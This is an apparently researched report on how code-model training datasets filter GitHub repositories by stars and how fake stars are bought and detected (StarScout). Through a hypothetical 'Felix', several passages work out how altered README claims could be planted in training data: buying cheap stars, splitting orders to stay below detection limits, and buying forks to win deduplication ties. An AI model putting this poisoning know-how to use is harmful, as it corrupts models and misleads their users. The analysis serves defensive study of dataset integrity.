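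### How much weight models give to this material

Developers who start from similar collections use very different amounts of prose from repositories. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) groups Markdown with configuration files and filters it to limit the number of files. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) adds GitHub issues and 5.6 billion tokens of Markdown to a selection of seven programming languages.

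Ant Group teams built Ling-Coder-Lite by training a general-purpose model on another 3.2 trillion tokens, most of them code. They report the data mixture for each training stage, and their "code-related" text includes Markdown, web pages, discussions, notebooks and code paired with comments.

| Stage | Total tokens | Code-related share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 870 billion | 3.5% |
| Second | 1.7 trillion | 13% |
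| Final | 630 billion | 6% |

This comes to about 290 billion tokens, or 9% of the additional training. Markdown made up 11 billion of the 119 billion distinct tokens of code-related text. If the teams sampled that text evenly, Markdown was a little under 1% of the additional training.

General-purpose models also use repository prose, usually as part of their code data. SmolLM2 was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Code made up 10% of the mixture for the first 6 trillion, 20% for the next 2 trillion and 24% for the last trillion. Its developers switched to Stack-Edu after 8 trillion tokens to save some of their best data for the end, where they expected it to have the most effect. If Markdown kept its natural share of Stack-Edu, it made up 2% to 3% of the final trillion tokens, and a README that passed the filter could have appeared about twice in that stage alone.

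*Common Corpus* (2025), a collection for general-purpose models, takes 283 billion tokens of code data from the first two versions of The Stack and reuses StarCoder2's filters. Its list of discarded data formats includes CSV and JSON but not Markdown. The rules Lozhkov and colleagues wrote for StarCoder2's code models therefore also affect which READMEs reach general-purpose models.

The order of the files may matter as well as their number. StarCoder2's training text puts each repository's files in random order, so the README can appear anywhere. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a later stage of training with repositories from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 corpus, where the README comes before the code. A model trained this way learns to predict a program from its description, so the README's wording could have more influence than it would at the end. This recipe is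 also harder to exploit with text alone because, for most languages, at least a fifth of a repository's code files must import another file from the same repository. That rules out a project with only a README and one small script.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can do sums like these. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, surveys what developers disclose. For Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, the published figure is 411 billion tokens from GitHub. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI named broad categories such as web data and "code and math data" but gave no proportions or detailed list of sources. Meta did not publish a detailed breakdown for the Llama model in the survey either. The companies' published descriptions do not show whether READMEs make up a large share of the training data, are heavily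 filtered or are left out.

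## Star thresholds, and the SantaCoder experiment that tested one

Version 3 of The Stack requires stars only for forks, but other dataset builders have set a star threshold for every repository. They exclude all files from projects below the threshold, however good the files are.

Builders have used or tested thresholds from 5 stars to just over 100. These are small numbers for well-known software. The 5,000 most-starred repositories examined in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) all had at least 1,596 stars. A threshold in this range mostly separates projects that almost nobody has noticed from projects that a few people, or a few dozen, have starred.

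### The Pile and PolyCoder

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) built The Pile, a large open corpus for general-purpose language models. They took GitHub text only from repositories with more than 100 stars, using stars as a proxy for quality. They took the idea from WebText, a dataset that OpenAI had built from web pages that Reddit users shared and upvoted. Another part of The Pile applied the same idea to web pages, keeping a link only if the Reddit posts that shared it had a combined score of at least 3.

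Gao and colleagues used GitHub's search to list repositories, then copied each one and extracted its text files, up to 100 kilobytes per file. READMEs are text files and rarely that long, so most were included with the code. The team left quality filtering to future work, so the star count was the main test of quality for this part of the corpus. To limit its size, they kept a random 15% of the text. A README in a repository with 101 stars therefore had roughly a 15% chance of being included in The Pile.

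Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, used a lower threshold for PolyCoder, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. In October 2021 they copied the most popular repositories with at least 50 stars in each of 12 programming languages. They stopped at about 25,000 repositories per language so that the most popular languages would not dominate. Python and JavaScript reached that limit, so their real cutoff was probably higher than 50 stars. Only 4,991 Rust repositories and 1,497 Scala repositories met the threshold.

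Xu and colleagues kept only the files in each project's main programming language, which excluded every README regardless of star count. Even if Mara's project had had 5,000 stars, her two-minute claim would have been left out unless she had repeated it in a comment in a program file.

*Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024), a study of finished models, describes both of these thresholds and also sets a minimum of 50 stars for the repositories in its own experiments.

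### Why builders use thresholds

A star threshold is very easy to apply. GitHub publishes the star count with a repository's other details, so a dataset builder can filter repositories before downloading any. This saves a lot of work when the starting list is long. Tu and colleagues, for example, compiled a list of about 192 million repositories for UltraData-Code.

In *DAVINCI-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) required at least 10 stars for the repositories they collected themselves. They describe this threshold as a first quality gate that keeps only repositories "with demonstrated community adoption". They class it among the simple rules that belong at the start of data processing because they need no trained model, run on ordinary processors and are easy to understand.

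GitHub is also full of coursework, abandoned experiments and repositories with a single practice file. Few of these attract a star. If a project has 10 stars, at least 10 accounts have noticed it, which is weak evidence of quality but more than there is for most repositories.

A star threshold can also make it more expensive to plant claims in training data. Felix can upload a thousand repositories with altered READMEs for almost nothing, but he would need 10,000 stars to get them all past a 10-star threshold, so how much protection this gives depends on the price of stars.

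The usual justification for a threshold, though, is that popular repositories contain better training data, and this can be tested.

### The SantaCoder experiment

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) asked, "Do popular repositories contain good quality code?" They were working for BigCode and wanted to settle the data rules for a larger model. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter baseline model on 268 gigabytes of Java, JavaScript and Python from The Stack, after removing near-duplicates, files that looked like data, and some personal information.

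They then trained four more models of the same size, each with one additional filter on the data. Each run covered 118 billion tokens and took 3.1 days on 96 GPUs.

| Added filter | What it keeps | Data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | files from repositories with at least 5 stars | 69% |
| Comments | files with a ratio of comments to code between 1% and 80% | 20% |
| Stricter duplicate removal | fewer near-duplicates, with a similarity threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.85 | 20% |
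| Characters per token | files that do not break into unusually short tokens | 5% |

The star filter removed by far the most data, cutting 65% of the Python, 67% of the Java and 75% of the JavaScript. The team set the threshold at five stars because they believed a lower number would not indicate popularity. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars, while raising the threshold from 5 to 10 would have removed only another 5% of the data. Qin and colleagues' 10-star rule is therefore probably not much stricter than the one in this experiment.

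#### The scores

The team tested the models on MultiPL-E, which translates two sets of Python problems into other languages. The sets are HumanEval, which Kocetkov and colleagues also used, and MBPP, a collection of basic exercises. The model reads a description of a function and writes the code, and hidden tests check whether it works. In a separate test, the model had to reproduce a single line removed from a working solution.

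The table gives the percentage of problems solved, or of lines reproduced exactly. The first figure in each cell is for the baseline model and the second for the model with the star filter.

| Test | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 1 attempt | 10 → 8 | 12 → 8 | 12 → 10 |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 35 → 30 | 33 → 30 | 36 → 31 |
| MBPP, 1 attempt | 23 → 18 | 25 → 19 | 27 → 24 |
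| MBPP, 100 attempts | 54 → 49 | 64 → 59 | 67 → 63 |
| Missing line | 64 → 54 | 61 → 57 | 42 → 37 |

The star filter lowered every score. Stricter duplicate removal raised the 100-attempt scores on both problem sets in all three languages. The comment filter usually helped a little, and the filter on characters per token made little difference to scores on the programming problems. For the final SantaCoder model, the team combined the comment filter with stricter duplicate removal, left out the star filter, and trained for twice as long.

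A single cell of this table is weak evidence, since five points on HumanEval is about eight problems. The agreement between cells is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them compare the same two models, one trained with the star filter and one without. If the star-filtered run happened to turn out badly, all its scores would be lower. Still, none of the other three filters lowered the scores in every cell.

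#### Less data or worse data

The star-filtered model had less than a third as much text to learn from, which alone might have lowered its scores. At three to four characters per token, 118 billion tokens is roughly one and a half passes through the full dataset but about five through the star-filtered one.

Ben Allal and colleagues considered this explanation. They point out that the star-filtered model fell behind on HumanEval early in training, and conclude that data quality was partly to blame, along with the amount. Their argument is reasonable, because if the gap opened during the first pass through the smaller dataset, both models had by then read the same amount of fresh text, so repetition can't explain it. A better check, which the team did not run, would have been to train another model on a random 31% of the files. This would have matched the amount of data without selecting for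 popularity.

The filter also raised Python's share of the data from 28% to 32% and cut JavaScript's from 31% to 25%. JavaScript's smaller share may explain some of the drop in its scores, but the Python scores fell even though Python's share grew.

### A second test with the same result

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *OpenCoder* with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, again using a threshold of five stars. The model trained on unfiltered code did better.

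They also compared the two models' training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training text. The star-filtered model had the lower loss but wrote worse programs. Huang and colleagues suggest that code from starred repositories is cleaner but less varied. To check, they converted files from both datasets into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar files close together, and plotted them. The plot showed that the filter had changed the spread of the data and reduced its variety. They conclude that stars are "not an optimal choice" for filtering.

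In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal and colleagues attribute the drop partly to poorer data, whereas Huang and colleagues think the data was better but too narrow. If the problem is a lack of variety, builders may do little harm by applying a threshold to only part of a corpus, as long as the rest is broad. But if starred code is worse training material, the threshold does harm wherever they apply it.

### How far the result reaches

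Both experiments used small models, so they don't show how a strict star threshold would affect a larger one. The harm may be greater, because larger models usually train on far more text, and a builder who discards two-thirds of the available code has to repeat the rest more often or find other sources.

The benchmarks may also have put the star filter at a disadvantage. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short exercises solvable without looking at any other file. Students upload many solutions to similar exercises, mostly to repositories that nobody stars, while popular repositories tend to contain large programs whose parts depend on one another. The star filter may therefore have removed practice material that helps with these tests. The models can't simply have memorised the answers, because Ben Allal and colleagues had removed files that contained the benchmarks' problems.

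A result from Tu and colleagues makes this more plausible. They continued training a model of about one billion parameters on Python files selected for explicit problem-solving logic. It solved an average of 43% of problems across HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both, compared with 25% for the same model trained on unselected Python. Scores on these benchmarks evidently depend a lot on how much exercise-like code the data contains. A star threshold could do better on a test of repairing faults in large projects.

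The experiments provide even less evidence about READMEs, because the SantaCoder models trained only on program files in three languages, without any Markdown. One test did involve writing English. The models wrote docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions, and were scored on how closely the wording matched the original. The star-filtered model scored 18.04, the best of the four filters, against 17.67 for the baseline. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to the larger share of Python in the data. The gain is small, but it contrasts with the programming tests, where the star-filtered model did worse than the baseline.

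A docstring that matches the original wording can also be false, because the test counts whatever the programmer wrote as correct. Popular projects may well have more accurate READMEs, because more people read them and report mistakes, but their READMEs may also be more promotional. SantaCoder's scores don't measure README accuracy, but a researcher could do so by drawing READMEs from above and below a star threshold and running the software to check a sample of their claims.

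### Stars as a label in StarCoder

For its next model, BigCode wrote star counts into the training text. *StarCoder* (2023) describes placing them at the top of the file, along with the repository's name and the file's name. To stop the model from learning exact numbers, the team sorted the counts into five bands: 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and more than 1,000. The team included each of the three details independently, with a probability of 20%, so that the model would also learn to work without them.

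This approach keeps unpopular code in the training data and lets the model learn how popular code differs from it. Markdown made up almost 10% of the data, so READMEs could carry the label too. Mara's repository has 40 stars, so her README would have appeared under the label "10–100" about one time in five. If Felix had bought 1,001 stars, his README would sometimes have appeared under the label for the most popular projects. A model might learn to treat text under that label differently, but the paper does not test whether it becomes more likely to repeat the claims in that text. BigCode stopped using the label when it trained StarCoder2.

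### A ten-star rule in 2026

Qin and colleagues kept a star threshold despite these results when they built daVinci-LLM, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters. It trained on 8 trillion tokens, about 12% of them from code sources. They applied the 10-star minimum to their own collection and then passed the files through OpenCoder's quality filters, even though Huang and colleagues had argued against choosing code by stars. This left 187 billion tokens.

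The model's other large source of GitHub code was a published Nemotron dataset, which contributed 220 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues describe its filters for licences, duplicates and quality, but mention no star threshold. If there was none, more than half of the model's original GitHub code came from a source open to repositories without stars. Harbourtide could then have entered without stars, provided it had a permissive licence and passed the other filters. The mixture also fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, because the second source may restore some of the variety that the threshold removes.

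### Letting a model score the files

The main alternative to judging a repository by its popularity is judging each file by its text. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes the most detailed case for having a model do this. It reports no star threshold for ordinary code files. The team removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, then used a model to score the rest.

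To build the scorer, the team asked a large language model to rate 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and how easily other programmers could reuse the code. The team then trained a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict these ratings and ran it over the full collection. To keep the data varied, they discarded only about the lowest-scoring 10%, which left about 1 trillion distinct tokens.

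The ByteDance team objects to hand-written rules in general. Such rules can conflict, they reflect their writers' preferences, and somebody has to maintain them for dozens of languages. Experts also disagree about what good code looks like. Some think a file full of comments helps a model understand the program, while others think it dilutes the code. The team's example is a short program that prints a message for each range of temperatures. It is tidy and well documented, so a rule about the number of comments would accept it, but it prints "Very Cold" where it should print "Cold" according to its documentation.

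A model that reads the whole file can at least look for such a contradiction, and the scoring instructions cover logical errors. It still can't check a claim like Mara's. READMEs also score badly, because the instructions give zero to any file with little or no effective logic. Some Markdown probably got through, since the team lists it among the 89 languages in the training data.

Scoring files with a model takes much more work than applying a star threshold, because the builder has to download every file and run a model on it. It also doesn't always produce a better model. Tu and colleagues used Seed-Coder's instructions to train a quality scorer. When they selected Python files by that score alone, a model trained on them solved 24% of the benchmark problems, slightly fewer than the 25% with no selection. One likely reason is that 92% of the files passed, so the filter changed very little.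 The improvement to 43% came mainly from selecting for problem-solving logic, with the quality score as a supplement.

### Thresholds for project histories

ByteDance's team argued against hand-written rules, but it used four of them, including a minimum star count, to choose repositories for another part of its data. It collected 74 million commits, or saved changes, from 140,000 repositories that each had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance.

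These rules matter for READMEs because each training example includes the project's README from before the change, along with a list of the project's folders and the five most relevant files. The model must predict which files the programmer changed and how. The collection averages about 530 commits per repository, so a sentence that stayed in a README for years could appear in hundreds of examples.

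The true number is probably lower. The finished set has about 100 billion tokens, only 1,350 per commit collected, so the team must have dropped many examples or cut them short. The README also serves as background for the prediction, so the model may learn less about the README's claims than it would from ordinary training on it. Still, this is the only case here in which passing a star threshold could make a README appear many times.

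*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar practice. Its developers build software-engineering exercises from issues, pull requests and commit histories, and exclude repositories with few stars, no activity in recent years or mainly non-code content. A star threshold makes more sense for this kind of data than for single files, since a project that nobody uses rarely has informative discussions or a long record of fixes. Excluding non-code repositories also removes projects that are little more than a README, even if they have thousands of stars.

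### UltraData-Code and the return of lower-ranked copies

The October 2026 description of UltraData-Code gives no minimum star count. Tu and colleagues record each repository's stars, but the steps they describe use them only to help rank near-duplicates, as The Stack does. UltraData-Code keeps about half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, rounded up, while The Stack keeps only one.

If Mara's README and Felix's altered copy are the only two files in their group, the one from the repository with more stars stays. Mara's repository has 40, so Felix's would need more than 40 for his copy to replace hers. If he uploads a second altered copy, the group has three files and two of them stay. Mara's still ranks first, but one of Felix's now stays too, even if neither of his repositories has any stars.

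This applies to the broad first tier of the dataset, which includes Markdown. The smaller second tier, where models select the files, covers only 11 programming languages and excludes READMEs.

### Repositories with 0, 10 and 100 stars

The table covers the case where Harbourtide has a permissive licence, is not a fork, has no near-duplicates and passes every filter unrelated to stars. The last column is about the README, because some datasets include a repository but leave out its README.

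| Dataset | 0 stars | 10 stars | 100 stars | Can the README get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | no | no | no, it needs 101 | yes, with a chance of about 15% |
| PolyCoder | no | no | yes, unless its language has reached the limit | no |
| SantaCoder's test filter | no | yes | yes | no |
| daVinci-LLM, own collection | no | yes | yes | depends on the later filters |
| Seed-Coder, code files | yes | yes | yes | possibly, but the scoring works against it |
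| Seed-Coder, commits | no | no | yes, with enough forks, commits and days | yes, as background |
| UltraData-Code, first tier | yes | yes | yes | yes |

How much a star helps Felix depends heavily on the dataset. His first 10 stars would get his repository into daVinci-LLM's own collection, but UltraData-Code would include his README even if he had no stars. With 100 stars, he would meet one of the four conditions for Seed-Coder's commit data, but his repository would still need 100 days of maintenance.

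## The market for fake stars and how it was measured

Felix could buy enough stars to pass most of these thresholds for less than $15. Several websites openly sell GitHub stars, and in July 2024 the cheapest charged 10 cents per star. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of public records for signs of this trade. It counts a star as fake if somebody bought it, swapped it for another star or gave it in return for a reward, because such a star is no evidence of whether a real user likes the project.

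### Three ways to get fake stars

The simplest way is to buy them. Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, through their own websites, messaging apps and shopping sites such as Taobao. He and colleagues found these seven offers with an ordinary web search:

| Price per star | Smallest order | Cost of smallest order | Promised delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100 stars | $10 | within a week |
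| $0.12 | 50 stars | $6 | hours |
| $0.12 | 20 stars | $2.40 | instant |
| $0.21 to $0.41 | 100 stars | $21 to $41 | hours |
| $0.38 | 100 stars | $38 | not stated |
| $0.67 | 100 stars | $67 | hours |
| $1.62 | 50 stars | $81 | 7 to 30 days |

Twenty stars for $2.40 would take a new repository past a threshold of 5 or 10 and above most repositories on GitHub. ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*, an analysis of the site's public event records, counts about 46.8 million repositories that have ever received a star, of which only about one in 14 has received ten. Felix would pay about $2,400 to get a thousand repositories past a 10-star threshold, since he can't order fewer than 20 stars for each.

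In May 2023, Shen and Sood bought 50 stars for each of 25 repositories that held new Python packages, as they report in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). The stars arrived over a few days, which Shen and Sood think may have been a way to avoid GitHub's automatic checks. The accounts that gave the stars were all created around 20 April, about three weeks before the order.

Developers can also swap stars through chat groups and a platform called GitStar, where members star one another's repositories. Swapping takes time instead of money, and the accounts may belong to real programmers.

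A project can also reward people for starring it. In 2021 the makers of OceanBase, a database from China's Alibaba group, offered gifts for stars, and their chief technology officer apologised after the offer caused controversy. GitHub's acceptable use policy forbids all three practices by banning inauthentic interactions, attempts to manipulate rankings, and activity in return for a reward.

### Why people buy them

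Programmers often look at star counts when choosing software, and some investors do the same when choosing start-ups, so a young company may buy stars to attract real users and investment. Job applicants buy them to make their GitHub profiles more impressive, and spammers and criminals buy them to make a repository look trustworthy.

None of the motives that He and colleagues report involves language models. If bought stars have helped text get into training data so far, that was probably a side effect. The effect on a dataset would be the same whatever the motive, because a crawler records how many stars a repository has, not why someone bought them.

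### How StarScout finds suspicious stars

He and his colleagues decided against buying stars for their study, because doing so would have paid the sellers and spammed other developers. Instead, they wrote a program called StarScout and ran it on GH Archive, which recorded 326 million stars between July 2019 and December 2024.

StarScout looks for two patterns, one for each way a seller can supply the accounts. Sellers who create new accounts for an order and then abandon them leave behind many accounts that have done almost nothing. If they reuse accounts instead, the same accounts keep starring the same customers' repositories at about the same time.

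#### Accounts that star once and stop

An account shows the low-activity signature if it has starred exactly one repository and has at most one other recorded event, which must be in the same repository on the same day. An account that stars Felix's program, forks it the same day and never does anything else would match.

A real person who signed up for GitHub, starred a friend's project and lost interest could look like a fake account, so StarScout counts accounts with this pattern only if at least 50 suspected fake stars went to the same repository. StarScout's developers chose 50 because merchants often sell no fewer than that.

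#### Accounts that move together

The second pattern is the lockstep signature, in which a group of accounts repeatedly stars the same group of repositories within short periods. A group of accounts *U* and a group of repositories *R* match if:

- *U* contains at least *n* accounts, and *R* contains at least *m* repositories;
- for every repository in *R*, at least *ρn* of the accounts starred it within some period of length *Δt*.

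He and colleagues set *n* to 50 accounts, *m* to 10 repositories, *ρ* to one half and *Δt* to 30 days. Each of the 10 or more repositories must therefore have received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day period, which can begin on a different date for each repository.

To see how the rule works, suppose it required only four accounts and three repositories, with half the accounts starring each repository within 30 days.

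| Account | Felix's tide program | A wallet app | A game tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 March | 5 April | no star |
| B | 9 March | no star | 20 May |
| C | no star | 11 April | 28 May |
| D | 30 June | 2 May | no star |

Two accounts starred Felix's program within a week of each other, three starred the wallet app within 27 days, and two starred the game tool within eight days. The group matches, even though no account starred all three repositories and D starred Felix's program months after the others. If B had starred Felix's program on 9 May instead of 9 March, no two of the program's stars would be within 30 days of each other, so only two repositories would qualify and the group would not match.

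A match requires only half the accounts, so a seller can't avoid detection simply by leaving a few accounts out of each order. Ordinary users can also match the pattern, but this is very unlikely to happen by chance with 50 accounts and ten repositories.

No practical method can find every such group among 326 million stars. StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook used to detect fake likes. CopyCatch starts with one repository, adjusts the time period and looks for the largest matching group it can build, then repeats from other starting points. It is fast but can miss groups. StarScout also divides the records into overlapping six-month periods to keep the search manageable.

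#### Separating campaigns from stray fake stars

A repository can receive fake stars that its owner never asked for. He and colleagues found small numbers of them on many very popular projects, and infer that sellers have their accounts star well-known software to look like ordinary users. StarScout's last step tries to set these cases aside. A repository counts as having a fake star campaign only if it meets both of these conditions:

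- in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars, and they made up more than half of that month's stars;
- suspected fake stars make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received.

If Felix's repository has 5 real stars and receives 100 fake ones in June, it meets both criteria. A framework with 20,000 real stars and 300 fake ones doesn't, because only 1.5% of its stars are fake.

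The 10% rule also excludes established projects that bought stars. If a project with 5,000 real stars bought 500 more, fake stars would make up only 9% of its total. The campaign figures therefore mostly describe repositories that had few real stars.

### How many fake stars there were

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars on 26,254 repositories, a little under 2% of all the stars in the records. The lockstep signature accounted for 4.93 million and the low-activity signature for 1.06 million. After the campaign step, 3.81 million suspected fake stars remained, on 18,617 repositories and from about 301,000 accounts, or roughly 200 per repository and 13 per account.

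Campaigns began to increase in 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak, in July 2024, 3,499 repositories with campaigns made up 16.66% of all those that received at least 50 stars that month. Only about 21,000 repositories received that many, and an unknown project could join them by buying 50 stars, so the figure doesn't mean that a sixth of GitHub's well-known projects had cheated.

He and colleagues sorted the accounts by activity and found three types. In the largest, with 78% of the accounts, starring repositories made up about 96% of all activity. Another 15% looked more like programmers, with their own repositories and code changes, though some of those repositories also appeared to be fake. The remaining 7% starred and forked in similar amounts, and probably belong to merchants who sell both stars and forks. The Stack uses forks to break ties between copies with equal stars, so Felix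 may be able to win a tie by buying forks from a merchant who also sells stars.

### What the fake stars promoted

About 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. By January 2025, 90.42% had disappeared from GitHub. GH Archive doesn't store the files, so He and colleagues could study the deleted repositories only by name. Most of the names advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots and cheats for video games, and many of the repositories were probably disguised malware.

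That left 1,783 repositories still online. The researchers read the README of every repository that had appeared on GitHub's Trending page or belonged to a published software package, and those of a random sample of the rest.

| Kind of project | On the Trending page (78) | Linked to packages (229) | Sample of the rest (299) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing | 20.5% | 9.6% | 31.1% |
| AI and language models | 32.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
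| Blockchain | 12.8% | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| Tools and applications | 19.2% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Tutorials and demonstrations | 5.1% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Web frameworks | 6.4% | 19.2% | 3.0% |
| Everything else | 3.8% | 23.6% | 7.3% |

The last column best represents a typical survivor, because the other two cover projects that had already reached an audience. Tutorials make up a fifth of that column, and some corpus builders use text filters that favour them.

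He and colleagues checked their sorting by having a language model classify the same repositories from their READMEs. The model's labels matched theirs fairly well, but it sometimes missed a phishing repository whose README looked respectable. A corpus builder who relies on a model to score READMEs could run into the same problem.

Few of these projects found real users. Of the 738 packages linked to repositories with campaigns, 70% had no other package depending on them. Socket, a security company that worked with the researchers, added StarScout's results to its product, which produced alerts for 283 of its customers' roughly two million software inventories.

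#### How many could reach a corpus

The short lives of these repositories limit their effect on training data. Hugging Face's crawler downloaded repositories for version 3 of The Stack in the summer of 2025, so it could not collect any that had disappeared by January. Archives save some deleted repositories, but probably few of these. World of Code, a large research archive, holds only a small portion of them.

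ClickHouse's figures include about 547,000 repositories with at least 100 stars. Even if all 1,783 surviving repositories had that many, they would make up only about one in 300. Star-buying campaigns like these therefore can't have changed much of the text in a large dataset. They could still determine which description of one obscure program gets in, which would be enough for Felix.

### Whether fake stars attract real ones

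Buying fake stars brings little real attention for the money. Hao He and colleagues tracked repositories with fake-star campaigns month by month and fitted a statistical model that predicts a repository's new real stars from its earlier real and fake ones. The table converts their results into the expected change in new real stars when the number of earlier real or fake stars doubles.

| | One month later | Two months later | After that |
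|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many real stars | 29% more | 11% more | 7% more |
| Twice as many fake stars | 5% more | 2% more | 3% fewer |

In the first month, fake stars have about a fifth of the effect of real ones, and after two months their effect turns negative. The researchers suggest that visitors lose interest when a project has many stars but little activity. But the model can't establish the cause, because inexperienced developers may be more likely both to buy stars and to write software that nobody wants.

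Shen and Sood avoided this problem by choosing at random which projects received stars. They selected 100 of 622 new Python packages and asked people they knew to star the repositories. They also bought stars for 25 of the 100. Over the following months, they found no detectable difference in downloads, forks, reported issues or other activity between the 100 packages and those they had left alone. The added stars didn't attract more real stars either.

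The experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one in the table, because the purchase was small and downloads vary enormously between packages. Shen and Sood warn that a larger or longer campaign might work better, but neither study gives a start-up much reason to buy stars.

For a corpus, however, it makes no difference whether the stars attract anybody, as long as they last until the crawler visits.

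Fake stars may last much longer, since GitHub removes them unevenly. One malicious repository that He and colleagues examined had lost almost all of its 149, while another still had 175 of its 197 after a year. GitHub had also removed every star from some malicious repositories but left the repositories up.

### How reliable the figures are

The evidence is stronger on how often the StarScout detector misses fake stars than on how often it flags real ones. A security company had already identified a criminal network on GitHub that included 847 repositories, each with more than 50 stars from a group of 15,672 suspicious accounts. StarScout found 688 of the repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts.

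That is a good result for this kind of network, which used many accounts on many repositories and so fits the lockstep signature well. It shows less about how well StarScout detects a start-up that buys stars once, and almost nothing about how well it detects stars given in return for gifts. Experienced developers rewarded by a company for starring its project have long, varied histories and no reason to star the same ten repositories as each other. Neither signature would pick them out, so StarScout mainly measures stars that were sold.

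False alarms are harder to count because people outside GitHub usually can't prove that a particular star is fake, so He et al. measured the share of flagged repositories and accounts that had since been deleted. If GitHub removes cheats, that share should be higher than in a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars and the accounts that starred them.

| | Random sample | Flagged by either signature | In campaigns |
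|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 5.03% | 70.05% | 90.42% |
| Accounts deleted | 3.54% | 18.77% | 57.07% |

The gap is large, and it widens after the campaign step, which suggests that the step filters out many wrongly flagged repositories. This is especially clear for the low-activity signature. Only 14% of the repositories it flagged on its own had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that remained after the campaign step.

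Deletion is only indirect evidence of fake stars. GitHub deletes malware and pirated software whether or not anyone bought stars for it, so the 90% partly reflects what the repositories contained. Deletion also doesn't support the flags on the 1,783 repositories that are still online, which include nearly all the projects an ordinary reader would take for legitimate software. He and colleagues avoid naming such projects. They point out that even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories, around 180 would be on the list by mistake. They also don't think StarScout's results alone are enough for GitHub to punish anyone, since GitHub can check private information such as the accounts' internet addresses.

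### Purchases too small to find

StarScout counts a repository as having a fake star campaign only if it has at least 50 suspected fake stars, so it misses the small purchases that would matter most for low star thresholds. If Felix bought 20 stars to pass a threshold of 5 or 10, his repository could not count as having a campaign, even if the accounts were obviously fake. The minimum makes sense for a study of the star trade because it avoids accusing people over a handful of odd accounts, but it means that the figure of 18,617 repositories doesn't show how many projects have paid for 10 or 20 stars.

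StarScout can miss an order of 50 fake stars because it counts a campaign only if a repository got more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month. Shen and Sood bought exactly 50 for each of their 25 repositories. StarScout might well have flagged their sellers' accounts if the same ones starred all 25 repositories within a few days, but the campaign step would then have dropped the repositories.

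Buyers can also split a large order. Buying 34 stars in each of three months would take Felix past The Pile's threshold of 100 without reaching 50 in any month.

A researcher could lower the minimum, but would then flag many more innocent projects. Five people who open GitHub accounts to star a classmate's homework look just like five accounts from a seller. For small purchases, the stargazers' other activity is almost the only evidence, and since the summer of 2026 outsiders have had access to much less of it.

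### What outsiders can still check

On 30 June 2026 GitHub announced that it would let only a public repository's administrators and collaborators see the list of accounts that had starred it. Until then, anyone could open the list. In *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views*, GitHub attributes the change to spammers, who had been using the lists to collect users' details. The limit covers both the web page and the API that programs use to request the data.

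The restriction took effect within weeks. Tianzhou (2026), in *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data*, reports that outsiders' requests for the data began returning "Not Found". This broke the charts on Star History, a website that plots how a project's star count has grown.

In September GitHub offered a replacement that gives star counts over time without the names behind them, as *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* announces and Cuilty and Iyer (2026) confirm in *From 2,500 requests to 24*, an article on GitHub's engineering blog. According to Tianzhou, in *The New GitHub Star History API*, it gives the number of stars for each day back to the week of a repository's creation. The old list stopped at 40,000 stars, a limit the replacement removes.

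Mara can therefore still see who has starred Harbourtide, but not who has starred Felix's copy. If a repository has fake stars, the people who would have bought them are now the only ones who can see which accounts gave them.

#### The gaps in GH Archive

StarScout didn't need those lists because it took its names and dates from GH Archive, but that source has deteriorated too. ClickHouse, which redistributes the archive's data, warns that since mid-2025 the archive has contained almost only push events, which record code uploads. Stars, forks, issues and comments are heavily undercounted for 2025 and 2026.

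*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) collected every public issue that users opened on GitHub from June to September 2026. For August, GH Archive held only about 2% as many. The paper measured issues rather than stars, so exactly how many stars the archive is missing is unknown. If the rate were similar, only about 20 of every 1,000 fake stars delivered would appear in the archive, too few for StarScout to detect.

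Missing records can also cause false alarms. The low-activity signature flags accounts that starred a repository and did almost nothing else, and a busy user may look like one of these in an archive with large gaps. Running StarScout unchanged on recent data would therefore miss real campaigns and flag ordinary users.

The gaps would be hard to fill afterwards. GitHub's documentation from July 2026 still shows account names in the star events of its public feed, so a researcher could record them as they appear. But since January 2025 the feed has covered only the previous 30 days, down from 90, according to GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024).

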